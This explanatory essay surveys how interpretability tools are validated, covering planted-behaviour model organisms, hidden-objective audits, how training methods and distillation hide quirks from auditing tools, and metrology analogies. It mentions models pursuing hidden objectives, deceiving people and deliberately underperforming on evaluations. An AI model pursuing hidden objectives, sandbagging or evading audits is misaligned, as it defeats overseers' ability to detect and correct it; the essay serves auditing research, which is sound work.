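The collection, InterpBench, contains 86 networks: 85 follow compiled programs, and one follows a simplified version of a circuit that other researchers worked out by hand in GPT-2, an early language model. When Gupta and colleagues compared weights directly, the new network's weights were distributed much like those of a network trained on the same task without constraints. They also ran a circuit-discovery method called ACDC on 11 tasks and removed every component it rejected. The new networks' remaining accuracy tracked that of ordinarily trained networks more closely than the compiled networks' did.

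They then compared five methods on 16 of the networks. ACDC patches connections and keeps those whose patching changes the output. Subnetwork probing learns which parts it can mask without harming performance, and has one version for components and one for connections. Edge attribution patching saves time by estimating the effect of patching from gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in each number. Its refined version averages gradients over several points between two inputs.

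ACDC beat subnetwork probing on components (p ≈ 0.0004), and a randomly chosen ACDC score would be higher than a randomly chosen subnetwork probing score about 74% of the time. An earlier comparison, based on circuits people had worked out by hand, had found the two about equal. Plain edge attribution patching did poorly, but its refined version was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC.

The way Gupta and colleagues trained the networks may have influenced this ranking. They noticed that the gradients were very small, possibly because they had trained each network until it passed every patching test on the validation data. That could explain why subnetwork probing and plain edge attribution patching, which both rely on gradients, did badly. They call InterpBench a worst-case test, arguing that a method that can't find circuits here won't find them in the most advanced models. But a method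 might fail here because of the small gradients and do better on a network not trained this way.

The researchers acknowledge that the circuits used as the answer key may not be entirely correct, because some components outside the circuits affected the output when they were set to zero instead of patched. Many researchers, however, regard zeroing as unreliable. Each network also performs a single small task, whereas a language model performs a great many with the same weights.

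### Planting a behaviour in a language model

Lindner and colleagues concede that nobody is likely to compile a full language model. To test tools on language models, researchers instead train a chosen behaviour into an existing one. They call the result a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people. Because the mechanism is learned in training, researchers know the behaviour they planted, such as favouring Italian food, but not the circuit that produces it.

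In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues had teams look for a model's planted objective without telling them what it was. The objective was to please the reward model, the program that scores a language model's answers during training. According to *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026), teams succeeded by inspecting which sparse-autoencoder features were active. Because the teams did not know the objective, this is better evidence than a researcher recognizing an answer she already knows. However, the teams had several techniques, so their success doesn't measure the sparse autoencoder alone, and a single planted objective cannot give an error rate.

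AuditBench, which Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues published in 2026, is a collection of models with planted behaviours. They made several variants of each behaviour, using different training objectives and extra adversarial steps, and found some variants easier to interpret than others. However, they did not match the variants for how strongly each showed its behaviour, so a variant may have been easy to interpret only because it misbehaved more often. They also reported a "tool-to-agent gap". As Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) explain in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, a tool can produce informative output without helping the AI agent doing the audit to identify the behaviour.

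*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder et al., 2026) raised a more basic worry, that a tool which succeeds on a model organism may be detecting traces of the training that produced it, much as a microscope can show a structure that the dye created. Researchers usually make a model organism by briefly training a finished model on data about one subject. Minder and colleagues compared the activations of such models with those of the originals. Adding an amplified version of the average difference back into the model as it wrote was often enough to reveal the planted behaviour. Mixing unrelated text into the training data weakened the traces, even when there was only a tenth as much unrelated text as behaviour data.

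### The Model Organism Lottery

If the traces come from the training, the same behaviour should be easier or harder to find depending on how researchers put it in. Szablewski and colleagues tested this with three harmless quirks. One model treats eight false claims about baking cakes as true, for example that the oven should be at 450°F and the butter straight from the freezer. Another favours Italian dishes whenever food comes up, and the third brings submarines into military topics.

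They planted each quirk in seven ways. Six of these start from a finished model and continue training it on one of three kinds of data:

- transcripts of conversations in which the quirk appears;
- synthetic documents, such as news articles, that convey the quirk indirectly;
- preference pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected answer to the same prompt, from which the model learns to make the preferred answer more likely.

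Each kind is used alone or mixed with an equal amount of ordinary data, which gives six methods. The seventh, "integrated" method uses OLMo, a small language model whose training data are public. It reruns the preference stage of OLMo's original training with a small part of the data altered to carry the quirk, about 2.4% for the cake facts. A real quirk might get in similarly, through a slight slant in a large and otherwise ordinary dataset. Training the integrated cake model used about 378,000 examples, whereas training afterwards on cake preference pairs alone used 2,688.

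Combining three quirks, seven methods and two base models (OLMo and Google's Gemma, each with about a billion weights) gives 42 organisms. Another 14 repeat the OLMo cake models with the training data in a different order, and five more were trained on freshly generated data to have the submarine quirk, which brings the total to 61.

Szablewski and colleagues then dealt with the weakness in AuditBench's comparison. They measured how often each organism showed its quirk on relevant prompts, and adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until organisms with the same quirk showed it about equally often. For OLMo the rates were roughly 30% for cakes, 12% for Italian food and 77% for submarines. Almost all organisms came within six percentage points of the integrated version. On unrelated prompts the quirk appeared in 0.14% of responses on average. They also tested whether an AI investigator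 could guess the quirk from an organism's ordinary answers. It could for the OLMo submarine models trained on synthetic documents, so they excluded all submarine models trained that way from the main results.

They tested four tools on these organisms:

- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions in plain language about another model's activations. The researchers fed it activations from prompts that had nothing to do with the quirk, collected its descriptions, and gave those to an AI investigator that had to say what the quirk was.
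- Activation steering changes the activations while the model is writing. If *h* is the activation at some layer and *d* is the average difference between the organism and its base model, steering replaces *h* with *h* + *αd*, where *α* is as large as possible without making the text incoherent. An investigator compared steered and unsteered answers to prompts such as "Tell me a story", and a grader scored its guess from 1 to 5.
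- The logit lens borrows the model's own last step. A transformer turns its final activation into probabilities for the next token by multiplying it by a matrix *U* and normalizing. The logit lens does the same to the activation at an earlier layer, so it reads off softmax(*Uh*), and people look at which tokens score highest.
- The Jacobian lens corrects for the fact that early layers may represent things differently from the last one. It computes softmax(*UJh*), where *J* is the average response of the final activation to small changes in *h*. At the last layer the two lenses are identical.

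The investigators for the oracles and steering did not know the quirk. The lenses had an easier test, because a judge who knew the quirk added up the probabilities of the relevant tokens among the top 100. This test measures whether a trace of the quirk is present, but not whether an auditor would notice it. To set a noise floor, the researchers had each quirk's judge score organisms with a different quirk, and they discounted readings no higher than that floor.

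The table gives their logit-lens results for five OLMo submarine organisms, all of which showed the quirk at about the same rate. The last two columns show the average probability on submarine-related tokens at the best of three layers.

| How the submarine quirk got in | Responses with the quirk | Lens on the difference from the base model | Lens on the organism alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs, integrated | 80.5% | 3.4% | 0.08% |
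| Preference pairs afterwards, mixed | 77.5% | 9.5% | 0.05% |
| Preference pairs afterwards, unmixed | 74.9% | 20.8% | 0.05% |
| Transcripts afterwards, mixed | 76.6% | 16.2% | 0.02% |
| Transcripts afterwards, unmixed | 75.2% | 68.7% | 0.02% |

The readings in the third column differ twentyfold between organisms that behave alike. A researcher who tested the logit lens only on the last organism would think it excellent, but might give up on it after testing only the first. With oracles and steering, the integrated organisms had the lowest or nearly the lowest score for every quirk and both base models. The one exception came from the logit lens, which read the integrated Italian-food model comparatively well.

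Apart from that, the ranking of training methods depended on the quirk, the tool and the base model. Mixing in ordinary data had reliably weakened the traces for Minder and colleagues, but its effect here was inconsistent. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, it substantially lowered accuracy in two, substantially raised it in two and made little difference in four. Regenerating the submarine data made the quirk harder to find, although the organisms behaved as before. Reordering the cake data hardly changed anything, which suggests that chance in training does not explain the spread in results.

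Distillation lowered scores the most. The researchers had each organism (the "teacher") produce transcripts, then trained a clean "student" on them. The student always had the other base model, because models that share one can pass on traits through seemingly unrelated data. There were 96 students, 16 for each quirk and base model, including some whose teachers only had the quirk in their instructions. Students of trained teachers showed the quirk about as often as organisms trained directly, but investigators using activation oracles identified it only 16.3% of the time, compared with 41.1% for organisms trained directly. They identified it 5.6% of the time in students of teachers trained on preference pairs. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that students don't pick up the odd style of the original training data because they learn only from their teachers' ordinary-sounding answers.

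The tools also did much worse without the base model for comparison. On the submarine organisms, the lens reading from the organism alone never reached 0.1%. Outside auditors often have no earlier version of a commercial model to compare with. The developer may have one, but the difference between the two versions would also include everything else that training changed.

The models are small, their quirks are harmless, and the study covers only one stage at which a quirk might enter. The researchers expect quirks from earlier stages to be even harder to find, but they have not tested this. They also have not tested deception or other behaviour that worries auditors.

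### Wang, Bau and Wallace on damaged organisms

Wang and colleagues looked at what the extra training does to the rest of the model. They checked eleven earlier projects and found that all of them had measured how often the planted behaviour appeared, but none had fully reported whether the model could still hold a normal conversation. They propose that a good organism should meet three criteria:

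1. It shows the behaviour when the trigger is present and not otherwise.
2. It keeps the base model's abilities, which they measure with MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and MT-Bench, which scores answers in conversation.
3. Its outputs and activations look natural. For outputs, a judge sees solutions to maths problems and guesses whether the organism or its base model wrote them, so 50% is ideal. For activations, they decode the average difference from the base model into words and count how many relate to the planted behaviour.

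Several published organisms did badly. Researchers had trained the models in a suite called Pando to follow hidden rules, such as when to buy a car, by making them answer only yes or no. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of these models on preference pairs, which largely restored their conversation and reasoning, and then had an AI agent use various tools to work out each rule. The agent's success with the logit lens generally improved more on models that had recovered more of their abilities. In one model whose rule depended mainly on the brand of car, retraining moved the token "BMW" from an average rank of about 23 in the lens's list to about 8 in cases where that brand usually decided the answer.

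Among the original 80 models, the more capable ones had rules that were easier to recover, whichever tool the agent used. The same was true for an agent that had no tool and saw only ten examples of the model's decisions, and the model's general knowledge could not have helped that agent. The correlation arose because some rules were simpler than they looked, and simple rules were both easier to guess and less damaging to train in. Once the researchers controlled for this, the correlation disappeared. The correlation between changes after retraining holds up under the same check, because the agent without tools showed no such pattern there.

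Wang and colleagues also examined 19 of the OLMo organisms from the Lottery. Success with the logit lens correlated with MMLU score (+0.76), MT-Bench score (+0.61) and how natural the organism's reasoning looked (+0.58). These are rank correlations, which are +1 when two lists are in the same order and about 0 when they are unrelated. The more an organism resembled its base model, the more clearly the lens tended to show its quirk.

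Wang and colleagues' own organisms have more realistic faults. They trained Llama 3.1, an 8-billion-weight model from Meta, to let a patient's gender, age or race bias its answers to medical questions, and had an AI agent audit 163 versions. For gender, the Jacobian lens revealed less about models that conversed better (−0.40), but for race it revealed more about models that answered medical questions more accurately (+0.49). Wang and colleagues conclude that an organism's quality predicts what tools will find, but on this evidence the direction of that relationship depends on the bias.

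For building better organisms they recommend preference pairs, no mixing with general chat data, and a partial return to the base model. If *W*₀ stands for the base model's weights and *W*₁ for the organism's, they use

*W* = (1 − *q*)*W*₀ + *qW*₁,

with *q* between 0 and 1. In one model with the age bias, *q* = 0.8 left the bias as frequent as before, and moving towards the base restored much of the medical accuracy that training had cost. At *q* = 0.6 and below, the bias became too rare to be useful.

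### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Szablewski and colleagues found that more realistic training often made a quirk harder to find. Wang and colleagues found that model organisms closer to the base model, which they also regard as more realistic, were easier to interpret. They acknowledge that this seems counterintuitive, and like them, I would expect a model that training had changed less to be harder to interpret.

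However, the two results mostly concern different readings. The Lottery's main scores come from the difference between an organism and its base model, and an organism that has changed less presumably leaves a fainter difference. The correlation of +0.76 comes from the organism's own activations. When Wang and colleagues applied the logit lens to the difference, the correlation with MMLU fell to +0.16, which is not significant. None of their correlations for activation oracles was significant either. The table shows both patterns in one quirk, where the integrated organism has the lowest reading in the third column and the highest in the fourth.

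The readings in the fourth column are also tiny. For all five submarine organisms they come from layer 7, and Szablewski and colleagues put layer-7 readings without a reference model at or below their noise floor. The tokens that Wang and colleagues' judge counted as relevant at that layer included "/sub", "rail" and "defenders", and a few appeared in all five organisms regardless of training. Readings below the noise floor could still correlate with the training method, because preference training might change a model's activations in some general way that makes such tokens more prominent, with or without a submarine quirk. Researchers could check this by comparing the submarine scores of cake and Italian-food organisms across training methods.

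Wang and colleagues say that most of the correlation also comes from a difference in training data. Nine of the 19 organisms were trained on preference pairs and ten on transcripts or documents. Those trained on preference pairs usually scored higher both on the ability tests and with the lens. A comparison of 19 organisms in two groups can't show whether ability itself matters or whether preference training affects both scores.

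The Pando result is harder to explain away because Pando compares each model with a retrained version that follows the same rule. Two effects may work against each other. Crude training can damage a model so much that its activations become harder to read, and repairing the damage helps the lens. Among models in good condition, training that spreads a behaviour thinly through ordinary data leaves less for a tool to pick up. The distilled students would be a good test of this idea because their quirks were very hard to find. If they also score close to their base models on ability and naturalness, a model can be in good condition and still be hard to read.

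### What a known case has to share with a natural one

These experiments suggest several conditions for a planted case to predict success on a natural one. The behaviour should enter the model in roughly the way real misbehaviour does, because otherwise the tool may be detecting the style of the training data. The rest of the model should still work. The planted behaviour should be about as frequent as the natural one, or the test should cover a range of frequencies. The auditor should have only what a real auditor would have, which may exclude the base model and certainly excludes a judge who knows the answer. Sparse autoencoders did badly in the Lottery even with a base model for comparison and a judge who knew the quirk. With general prompts, only one of twelve organisms gave a reading above the noise floor, and only barely. With prompts about military topics, all five submarine organisms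 did, but an auditor would have had to know to ask about the military.

No single organism can meet all of these conditions for every kind of misbehaviour, so Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each tool on many organisms made in different ways. Finding a quirk in all of them is a much harder test than finding it in one, although every organism still contains a behaviour that somebody deliberately planted.

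The more direct test would use misbehaviour that nobody planted. Researchers have seen language models deceive people and deliberately underperform on evaluations without being trained to. They would first have to confirm such behaviour without the tool, for example from the model's outputs or training records. They would then give the model to auditors who did not know about the behaviour, along with similar models that lacked it, and count the misses and false alarms. Neither the Lottery nor the clinical study does this, since all of their organisms carry planted behaviours. This test would also be biased, because it could include only cases that somebody had already detected by other means. A tool could do well on all of them and still miss the behaviours that are hardest to see from outside, which are the ones auditors most need it for.

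## Thermometers, reference standards and comparisons between laboratories

Auditors who want to test an interpretability tool on natural misbehaviour first have to establish the misbehaviour without the tool. Early thermometer makers had a similar difficulty, because they had no thermometer known to be right to check theirs against. The philosopher Hasok Chang describes how scientists got past this in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). Metrology, the science of measurement, has since developed a system for checking whether different laboratories get the same answer. The question here is how much of that system could work inside a neural network.

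### Fixed points

In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that each workman marked his thermometers by his own standard, "without any agreement or reference to one another". Thermometer makers needed a fixed point, something that always happens at the same temperature. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture slides on Chang's book, lists many proposed fixed points, including the first night frost, melting butter, the cellars of the Paris Observatory and the hottest water a still hand could endure.

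Investigators could test a fixed point with a thermoscope, a device that shows changes in temperature but has no numbers. If the fluid rises to the same mark whenever the bulb is put in boiling water, boiling water is a good candidate for a fixed point. People first trusted thermoscopes because the fluid rose when things felt hotter. But a thermoscope can also be used to correct the senses. Someone who has had one hand in hot water and the other in cold will feel two different temperatures in the same lukewarm bowl, while the thermoscope shows only one.

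Boiling water was not a very reliable fixed point for thermometers. Its temperature depends on air pressure, so in the 1770s a Royal Society committee recommended a standard pressure. The Genevan scientist Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to remove the dissolved air, after which the water boiled at 112.2°C. Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac found that water boiled at 101.2°C in glass and 100.0°C in metal. By 1869 Georg Krebs had heated liquid water to 200°C.

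Henry Cavendish, a member of the committee, recommended putting the thermometer in the steam instead. Later experiments supported him, since steam stayed within a few tenths of a degree of 100°C even when the water below it was above 105°C. But around 1880 John Aitken showed that steam in dust-free air can cool below its usual condensing point without turning to water. The steam point had looked fixed because earlier measurements were made in ordinary air, which is dusty. A standard can therefore work for a century because of a condition that all its users share. Interpretability researchers who test their tools on the same few small models could be relying on such a condition without knowing it.

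### Regnault's test of agreement

Two fixed points settle where 0 and 100 go, but not the degrees between them. The simplest method is to divide the tube into 100 equal parts, which assumes that the fluid expands evenly. Different fluids then disagree: when a mercury thermometer reads 50, one filled with alcohol reads 44 and one filled with water reads 26. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement:

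1. We want to know a quantity *X*, the temperature, which we cannot observe directly.
2. We infer it from a quantity *Y* that we can observe, the height of the fluid.
3. For this we need a law, *X* = *f*(*Y*).
4. To test the law we would need to know the values of *X*, which is what the thermometer was for.

De Luc tried to get around this by mixing water. Equal amounts of water at 0 and 100 degrees should mix to 50 degrees, and his mercury thermometer read 48.7. In a similar test where the mixture should have been at 40 degrees, mercury read 38.6, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2, so he concluded that nature had given us mercury for making thermometers. However, his method relied on another untested assumption, that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree it warms. John Dalton objected in 1808 that the mixing experiment was of little use until someone settled whether this was true.

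In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault tested whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another, as they must if the type is accurate. Mercury thermometers made of different glass failed this test. When his air thermometer read 350°C, a mercury thermometer in crystal from Choisy-le-Roi read 360.5°C and one in ordinary glass read 354.0°C. He then compared two air thermometers that held air at different densities, and they agreed to within about 0.3°C up to 340°C.

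Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* (2026) points out that Regnault's test did not prove that the air thermometer was correct, only that it was more consistent than its rivals. At 320°C, a thermometer filled with a different gas differed from the air thermometer by nearly three degrees. The test also might not have produced a winner, since two types of thermometer could each have been consistent but disagreed with each other, or every type could have failed.

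Regnault's test is strong because it assumes only that a thing has one temperature at a time, whereas De Luc needed a theory of heat. Regnault used mercury thermometers, which he had discredited, to correct for the air in the thin tubes of his air thermometer. According to NYU, Chang thinks this was legitimate, partly because the correction was small and partly because Regnault was testing whether the final readings agreed, not how he had obtained them.

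Agreement between instruments is informative only if they differ in a way that could have made them disagree. Regnault varied the glass and the density of the air in his thermometers. Running the same interpretability tool twice with identical settings will give identical results, which shows only that the computation is repeatable.

### Improving a standard by repeated correction

Chang calls his general answer to the circle epistemic iteration. Scientists start from a standard they know is imperfect, use it to build a better one, and use the better one to correct the first.

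Daniel Fahrenheit, for example, tried to measure the temperature of a mixture of two liquids. If the vessel is colder than the mixture, it absorbs some of the heat and the measurement is too low. The experimenter would like to warm the vessel to the mixture's temperature first, but that is the temperature she is trying to find. Chang suggests setting the vessel to a guessed temperature, measuring the mixture, then setting the vessel to the measured temperature and repeating. Each measurement is closer to the true temperature, so she doesn't need to know it in advance. Suppose the true temperature is 60 degrees, the vessel holds a fifth as much heat per degree as the liquids, and the first guess is 50. The first measurement gives (5 × 60 + 50)/6, or 58.3, the second gives 59.7 and the third gives 59.95.

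The procedure works here because each round shrinks the error to a sixth of its previous size. Iteration does not guarantee this in general. NYU compares it with Newton's method for solving equations, which can fail to converge if the first guess is bad. Chang judges progress by qualities such as accuracy, consistency and scope. He does not claim that iteration brings scientists closer to the truth, since nobody could check that.

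The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* describes a process in which scientists answer "what is this quantity?" and "what counts as measuring it?" together, because they cannot answer either alone. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to measure something as poorly understood as deception in a language model. But temperature was easier to start with, because nearly everyone agrees that boiling water is hotter than snow. People disagree much more about whether a particular answer from a language model is a lie, a mistake or a guess.

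### Measurands, traceability and uncertainty budgets

Modern metrologists begin by saying exactly what they are measuring. The third edition of the field's international vocabulary, published by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), defines *measurand* as the "quantity intended to be measured". The previous edition defined it as the quantity "subject to measurement". The change matters because the two can differ. For example, a voltmeter draws a little current from a battery, which lowers the voltage it is reading, so the user has to correct the reading to get the battery's voltage without the meter connected.

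The next requirement is traceability. JCGM's *metrological traceability* entry defines a result as traceable if a "documented unbroken chain of calibrations" connects it to a reference, with each calibration contributing to the uncertainty. In an example from NIST, the US national measurement institute, an instrument company sends its best instrument to NIST, which calibrates it and returns it with a report of the results and their uncertainty. The company uses that instrument to calibrate a second one for daily work, which it then uses to calibrate the units it sells. Buyers send their units back after a suitable interval for recalibration.

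The reference at the top of the chain can be the definition of a unit. *What metrological traceability is and what it is not* (Theodorsson, 2022) explains that in laboratory medicine it can also be a reference material, which is a substance, such as a batch of blood serum, with a certified value for some property. A hospital laboratory measures the serum along with its patients' samples and checks whether it gets the certified value. The test is fair only if the serum responds to the laboratory's method as fresh blood would, a property called commutability.

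JCGM notes that a traceable result may still contain mistakes or be too uncertain for its purpose. For example, someone can misread an instrument that has an excellent calibration certificate.

Metrologists calculate the uncertainty with a budget, a list of everything that could make the result wrong and by how much. Suppose a laboratory is calibrating a thermometer in a water bath. Its reference thermometer contributes an uncertainty of 0.03 degrees, uneven warmth in the bath contributes 0.04, and reading the scale contributes 0.12. If these errors are independent, they combine as the root of the sum of the squares:

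√(0.03² + 0.04² + 0.12²) = 0.13.

The laboratory then usually doubles this to get an expanded uncertainty, here 0.26 degrees. The true value should fall within this margin about 95% of the time. The laboratory can also use the budget to decide what to improve. A perfect reference thermometer and a perfect bath would lower the total only from 0.13 to 0.12 degrees, so the laboratory should find a better way to read the scale. A budget covers only the errors somebody thought of, so one drawn up in 1800 would have left out dust.

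### Comparisons between laboratories

Comparing laboratories can reveal errors missing from their uncertainty budgets. A laboratory whose reference is 0.3 units too high can measure the same object all day and get almost the same number each time. Metrologists call this closeness repeatability, and under JCGM's *repeatability condition of measurement* the procedure, operators, equipment and place stay the same over a short period. Reproducibility is closeness under JCGM's reproducibility conditions, where the place, operators and equipment all change, so only a test of reproducibility could reveal the faulty reference.

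National measurement institutes check reproducibility through key comparisons. One institute sends a stable item around the others, or sends each a sample from the same batch. Each measures it and reports a value with an uncertainty. The organizers then work out a reference value and how far each institute's value is from it. According to AIST's *CIPM Mutual Recognition Arrangement*, institutes from 38 countries and two international organizations signed an arrangement in 1999 to accept one another's calibration certificates on the strength of such comparisons. Institutes also submit their claimed abilities to peer review and have to run a quality system.

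By about 2020 the arrangement covered institutes in 63 member states and 39 associated states and economies. Henson and Guliyeva, in *Review of the implementation and operation of the CIPM MRA*, count over 1,700 comparisons in the arrangement's public database and more than 25,000 entries describing what particular institutes can measure. The arrangement supports the work of some 70,000 accredited calibration and testing laboratories. An outside body accredits a laboratory after assessing its competence to perform specified tests, often partly by sending it samples.

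Organizers commonly score a laboratory's result with a number called E_n:

E_n = (*x* − *x*_ref) / √(*U*² + *U*_ref²).

Here *x* is the laboratory's value, *x*_ref is the reference value, and the two *U*s are their expanded uncertainties. The laboratory passes if E_n is between −1 and 1. If it reports 10.3 ± 0.2 and the reference is 10.0 ± 0.1, the difference is 0.3 and the denominator is √(0.04 + 0.01), or about 0.22. E_n is then about 1.34, so the laboratory fails.

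If the same laboratory had reported 10.3 ± 0.5, its score would have been 0.59 and it would have passed. The score is meant to test whether the laboratory was honest about what it knew, not how close its value was. A laboratory could pass every time by claiming enormous uncertainties, but few customers would then have a use for its certificates. A failing score also doesn't show what went wrong. About one honest result in twenty will fail by chance, and a laboratory that fails repeatedly still has to find out whether its uncertainty budget is missing something or someone made a mistake.

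### The MicroArray Quality Control project

Research techniques have gone through similar comparisons, and gene-expression microarrays are one of the best-known cases. A microarray is a chip with thousands of short pieces of DNA fixed to it, each matching a particular gene. Researchers wash labelled copies of a tissue sample's RNA over the chip, and the brightness of each spot indicates how active its gene was. In 2003 Margaret Cam's group at the US National Institutes of Health ran the same RNA on three commercial systems and found that the results agreed on very few of the genes whose activity had changed. This was a serious problem because companies hoped to use microarray data in applications to drug regulators.

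The US Food and Drug Administration led a large group of laboratories and manufacturers in the MicroArray Quality Control project, which published its main results in 2006. The design resembled a key comparison. The organizers chose two commercially available RNA samples, one pooled from human cell lines and the other from human brain tissue, and mixed them 3:1 and 1:3 to make two more. Three sites tested each main system, normally with five replicates of each sample.

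Nobody knew the true activity of every gene in these samples, but the mixtures gave the organizers a way to check the readings. If a system measures a gene at 400 in the first sample and 800 in the second, it should measure about 500 in the 3:1 mixture and 700 in the 1:3 mixture. If its readings for the mixtures don't fall between 400 and 800, or are in the wrong order, it has made an error.

The project reported good agreement. Each site listed the genes whose activity differed between the two original samples, and the lists from every pair of sites overlapped by at least 60%. Many pairs reached 90% when both sites used the same system, and many reached 80% when they used different systems. These figures are based on the ratio of a gene's activity in one sample to its activity in the other. Nobody expected the raw brightness of a spot to match between manufacturers, because it depends on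 the chip's chemistry. Part of the success therefore came from choosing a quantity that could match across systems.

In *Reproducibility of microarray data*, James Chen and colleagues (2007) reanalysed the data and reached a less favourable conclusion. About 30% of genes showed inconsistent patterns across five systems, and some genes changed a little on one system and a great deal on another even though the overall correlation was high. They also criticized using the overlap between gene lists to measure quality, because two laboratories can agree on a gene that has not changed. They argued that the project's recommended way of choosing genes could produce a list made up entirely of false positives if the samples did not differ.

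Another objection was that brain tissue and pooled cell lines differ in thousands of genes, so laboratories can agree about them fairly easily. A typical experiment compares much more similar samples, such as the same tissue with and without a drug. The project showed that much of the earlier disagreement came from how people processed the chips and analysed the data, but it could not show that a laboratory's list of genes from an experiment with subtle differences was correct. The same objection applies to tests that use behaviours planted in language models.

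### What the scheme would need inside a neural network

AI researchers have also called for better measurement. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) lists research priorities from an April 2025 meeting in Singapore of more than 100 participants from 11 countries, including metrology for assessing AI risk. Song, Xue and colleagues write that current approaches generally lack standardization, repeatability and precision, and that existing tests are often weak at measuring abstract concepts such as deception. They think better metrology would reduce the need for large safety margins. The document sets no standards itself, and its passage on metrology mostly concerns tests of AI systems' behavior rather than their activations.

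The first thing interpretability often lacks is a measurand. Some quantities inside a network are easy to specify, such as how much the probability of a certain next token falls when one attention head's output is replaced with its average over a published set of prompts. Two groups could both calculate that and get nearly the same number. "How deceptive the model is being" is harder to specify, because a group has to decide which prompts count as deception before it can build a detector, and groups that decide differently are measuring different quantities. Some findings are not measurements in the metrological sense. JCGM's *measurement* entry excludes properties that are only categories, so the label "deception feature" has no value to put into an E_n score, though the share of cases in which the label is right is a number that can be used in one.

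Psychologists have long worked with quantities like this. They test whether different procedures meant to measure the same trait, such as anxiety, give consistent results, and whether the results fit what they already believe about the trait. The philosopher Anna Alexandrova objects that well-being researchers often skip the theorizing and rely on people's everyday beliefs, which reduces the testing to a narrow technical exercise. The same objection applies to a group that trains a probe on whatever happened to be labeled "deceptive" in its prompts.

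Accuracy on test data does not settle what a probe measures. In *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, Indrė Žliobaitė (2026) trained two linear models to infer the air temperature from partly different sets of sensors. The models had similar errors, including on later data, and responded similarly to added noise, but their disagreement with each other varied systematically with the temperature. She concludes that researchers should deliberately train several versions of a model and compare them, which is essentially Regnault's test. Her evidence is limited to one dataset and those two models. Her data also included the actual temperature, so she could see how wrong each model was, whereas someone with two disagreeing deception probes usually has no true values to check them against.

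The second requirement, a reference item, looks easier to meet in AI than in most sciences. RNA degrades and metal reference weights pick up dirt, but a file of network weights can be copied exactly, and every laboratory can check that it has the right one. Compiled transformers and the InterpBench networks already come with a documented mechanism. The problem is commutability. The Model Organism Lottery tested models with planted quirks and showed that a tool can respond very differently to models that behave alike. The microarray project's mixtures suggest a partial remedy, which is to blend a model that has a planted behaviour with the original model in known proportions. But when Wang, Bau and Wallace moved a model with a planted age bias back towards its base, the bias did not fade in proportion, so nobody could have calculated the correct reading for each blend in advance.

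Existing methods are enough to meet the third requirement, a stated uncertainty. Suppose a laboratory's probe classifies 90% of 400 test cases correctly. The limited number of cases alone gives an uncertainty of about 1.5 percentage points. If retraining the probe with different random choices shifts the result by another 2 points, the combined uncertainty is 2.5 points, or 5 after doubling. Suppose a second laboratory, with its own 400 cases, gets 84%. If both laboratories count only the uncertainty from the limited number of cases, E_n is about 1.27 and their results disagree. If both also include the 2 points from retraining, which are easy to leave out of a paper, E_n is about 0.81 and their results agree.

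Government institutes have started to run joint tests of AI models, although these too test what models write. In an exercise led by Singapore's AI safety institute, participants including Japan, Australia, Canada, Kenya, South Korea and the UK tested two openly available models in ten languages with over 6,000 translated prompts. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* reports that both the models' safeguards and the reliability of an AI judge, compared with human reviewers, varied between languages. The exercise was designed to compare languages, whereas in a key comparison every laboratory measures the same thing, so any difference in the results must come from the laboratories.

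Interpretability researchers could now run a comparison between laboratories for a quantity they can already specify, such as the effect of replacing a particular attention head's output. They have begun to measure how much analyses of the same circuit disagree. If every group used the same model weights and the same written definition of the quantity, and reported its uncertainty, the comparison would help show how much of that disagreement comes from procedure.

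## Circuit discovery and whether two analysts reach the same result

Several laboratories could measure the effect of replacing one attention head's output and expect similar numbers. But researchers usually also want to know which parts of a network together produce a behaviour, and what each part does. The set of parts they identify is called a circuit. Finding one takes a series of decisions, and two competent analysts can make each of them differently.

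### Finding the indirect-object circuit

The most studied circuit in a language model is in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) examined how the model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences.

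Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, described the workflow that this and several similar projects had followed. For the indirect-object task it goes roughly like this:

1. Choose a behaviour, a set of prompts that produce it and a way to measure it. Here the measure is the logit difference, the raw score the model gives "Mary" minus the score it gives "John". It averages 3.56.
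2. Divide the network into units, such as attention heads and MLPs, and list the connections between them, called edges. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges.
3. Write a corrupted version of each prompt, which keeps the grammar but loses the information that the task depends on. "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for" has three different names, so none of them is the obvious answer.
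4. Use activation patching on one edge at a time, taking the new value from the corrupted prompt. If the output hardly changes, the edge carried little that the task needed.
5. Keep the edges whose effect exceeds a threshold.
6. Test the circuit's faithfulness by overwriting everything outside it and checking how much of the model's performance remains.

Ablation means overwriting activations to delete the information in them. The new values can be zeros, an average over many prompts (mean ablation) or values from one other prompt (resample ablation, the patching in step 4).

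Conmy and colleagues' algorithm, ACDC, automates steps 4 and 5. It works backwards from the output, testing edges one at a time for removal. In a test where the model had to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which other researchers had already found by hand. Each removal changes the network used to test the next edge, so the order of testing can affect the results, and in one case it did.

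Wang and colleagues did the search by hand and found 26 heads. Some of these detect that "John" appears twice, others steer later heads' attention away from the repeated name, and "name mover" heads then copy the remaining name to the output. When they replaced everything outside the circuit with averages, the circuit kept 87% of the logit difference.

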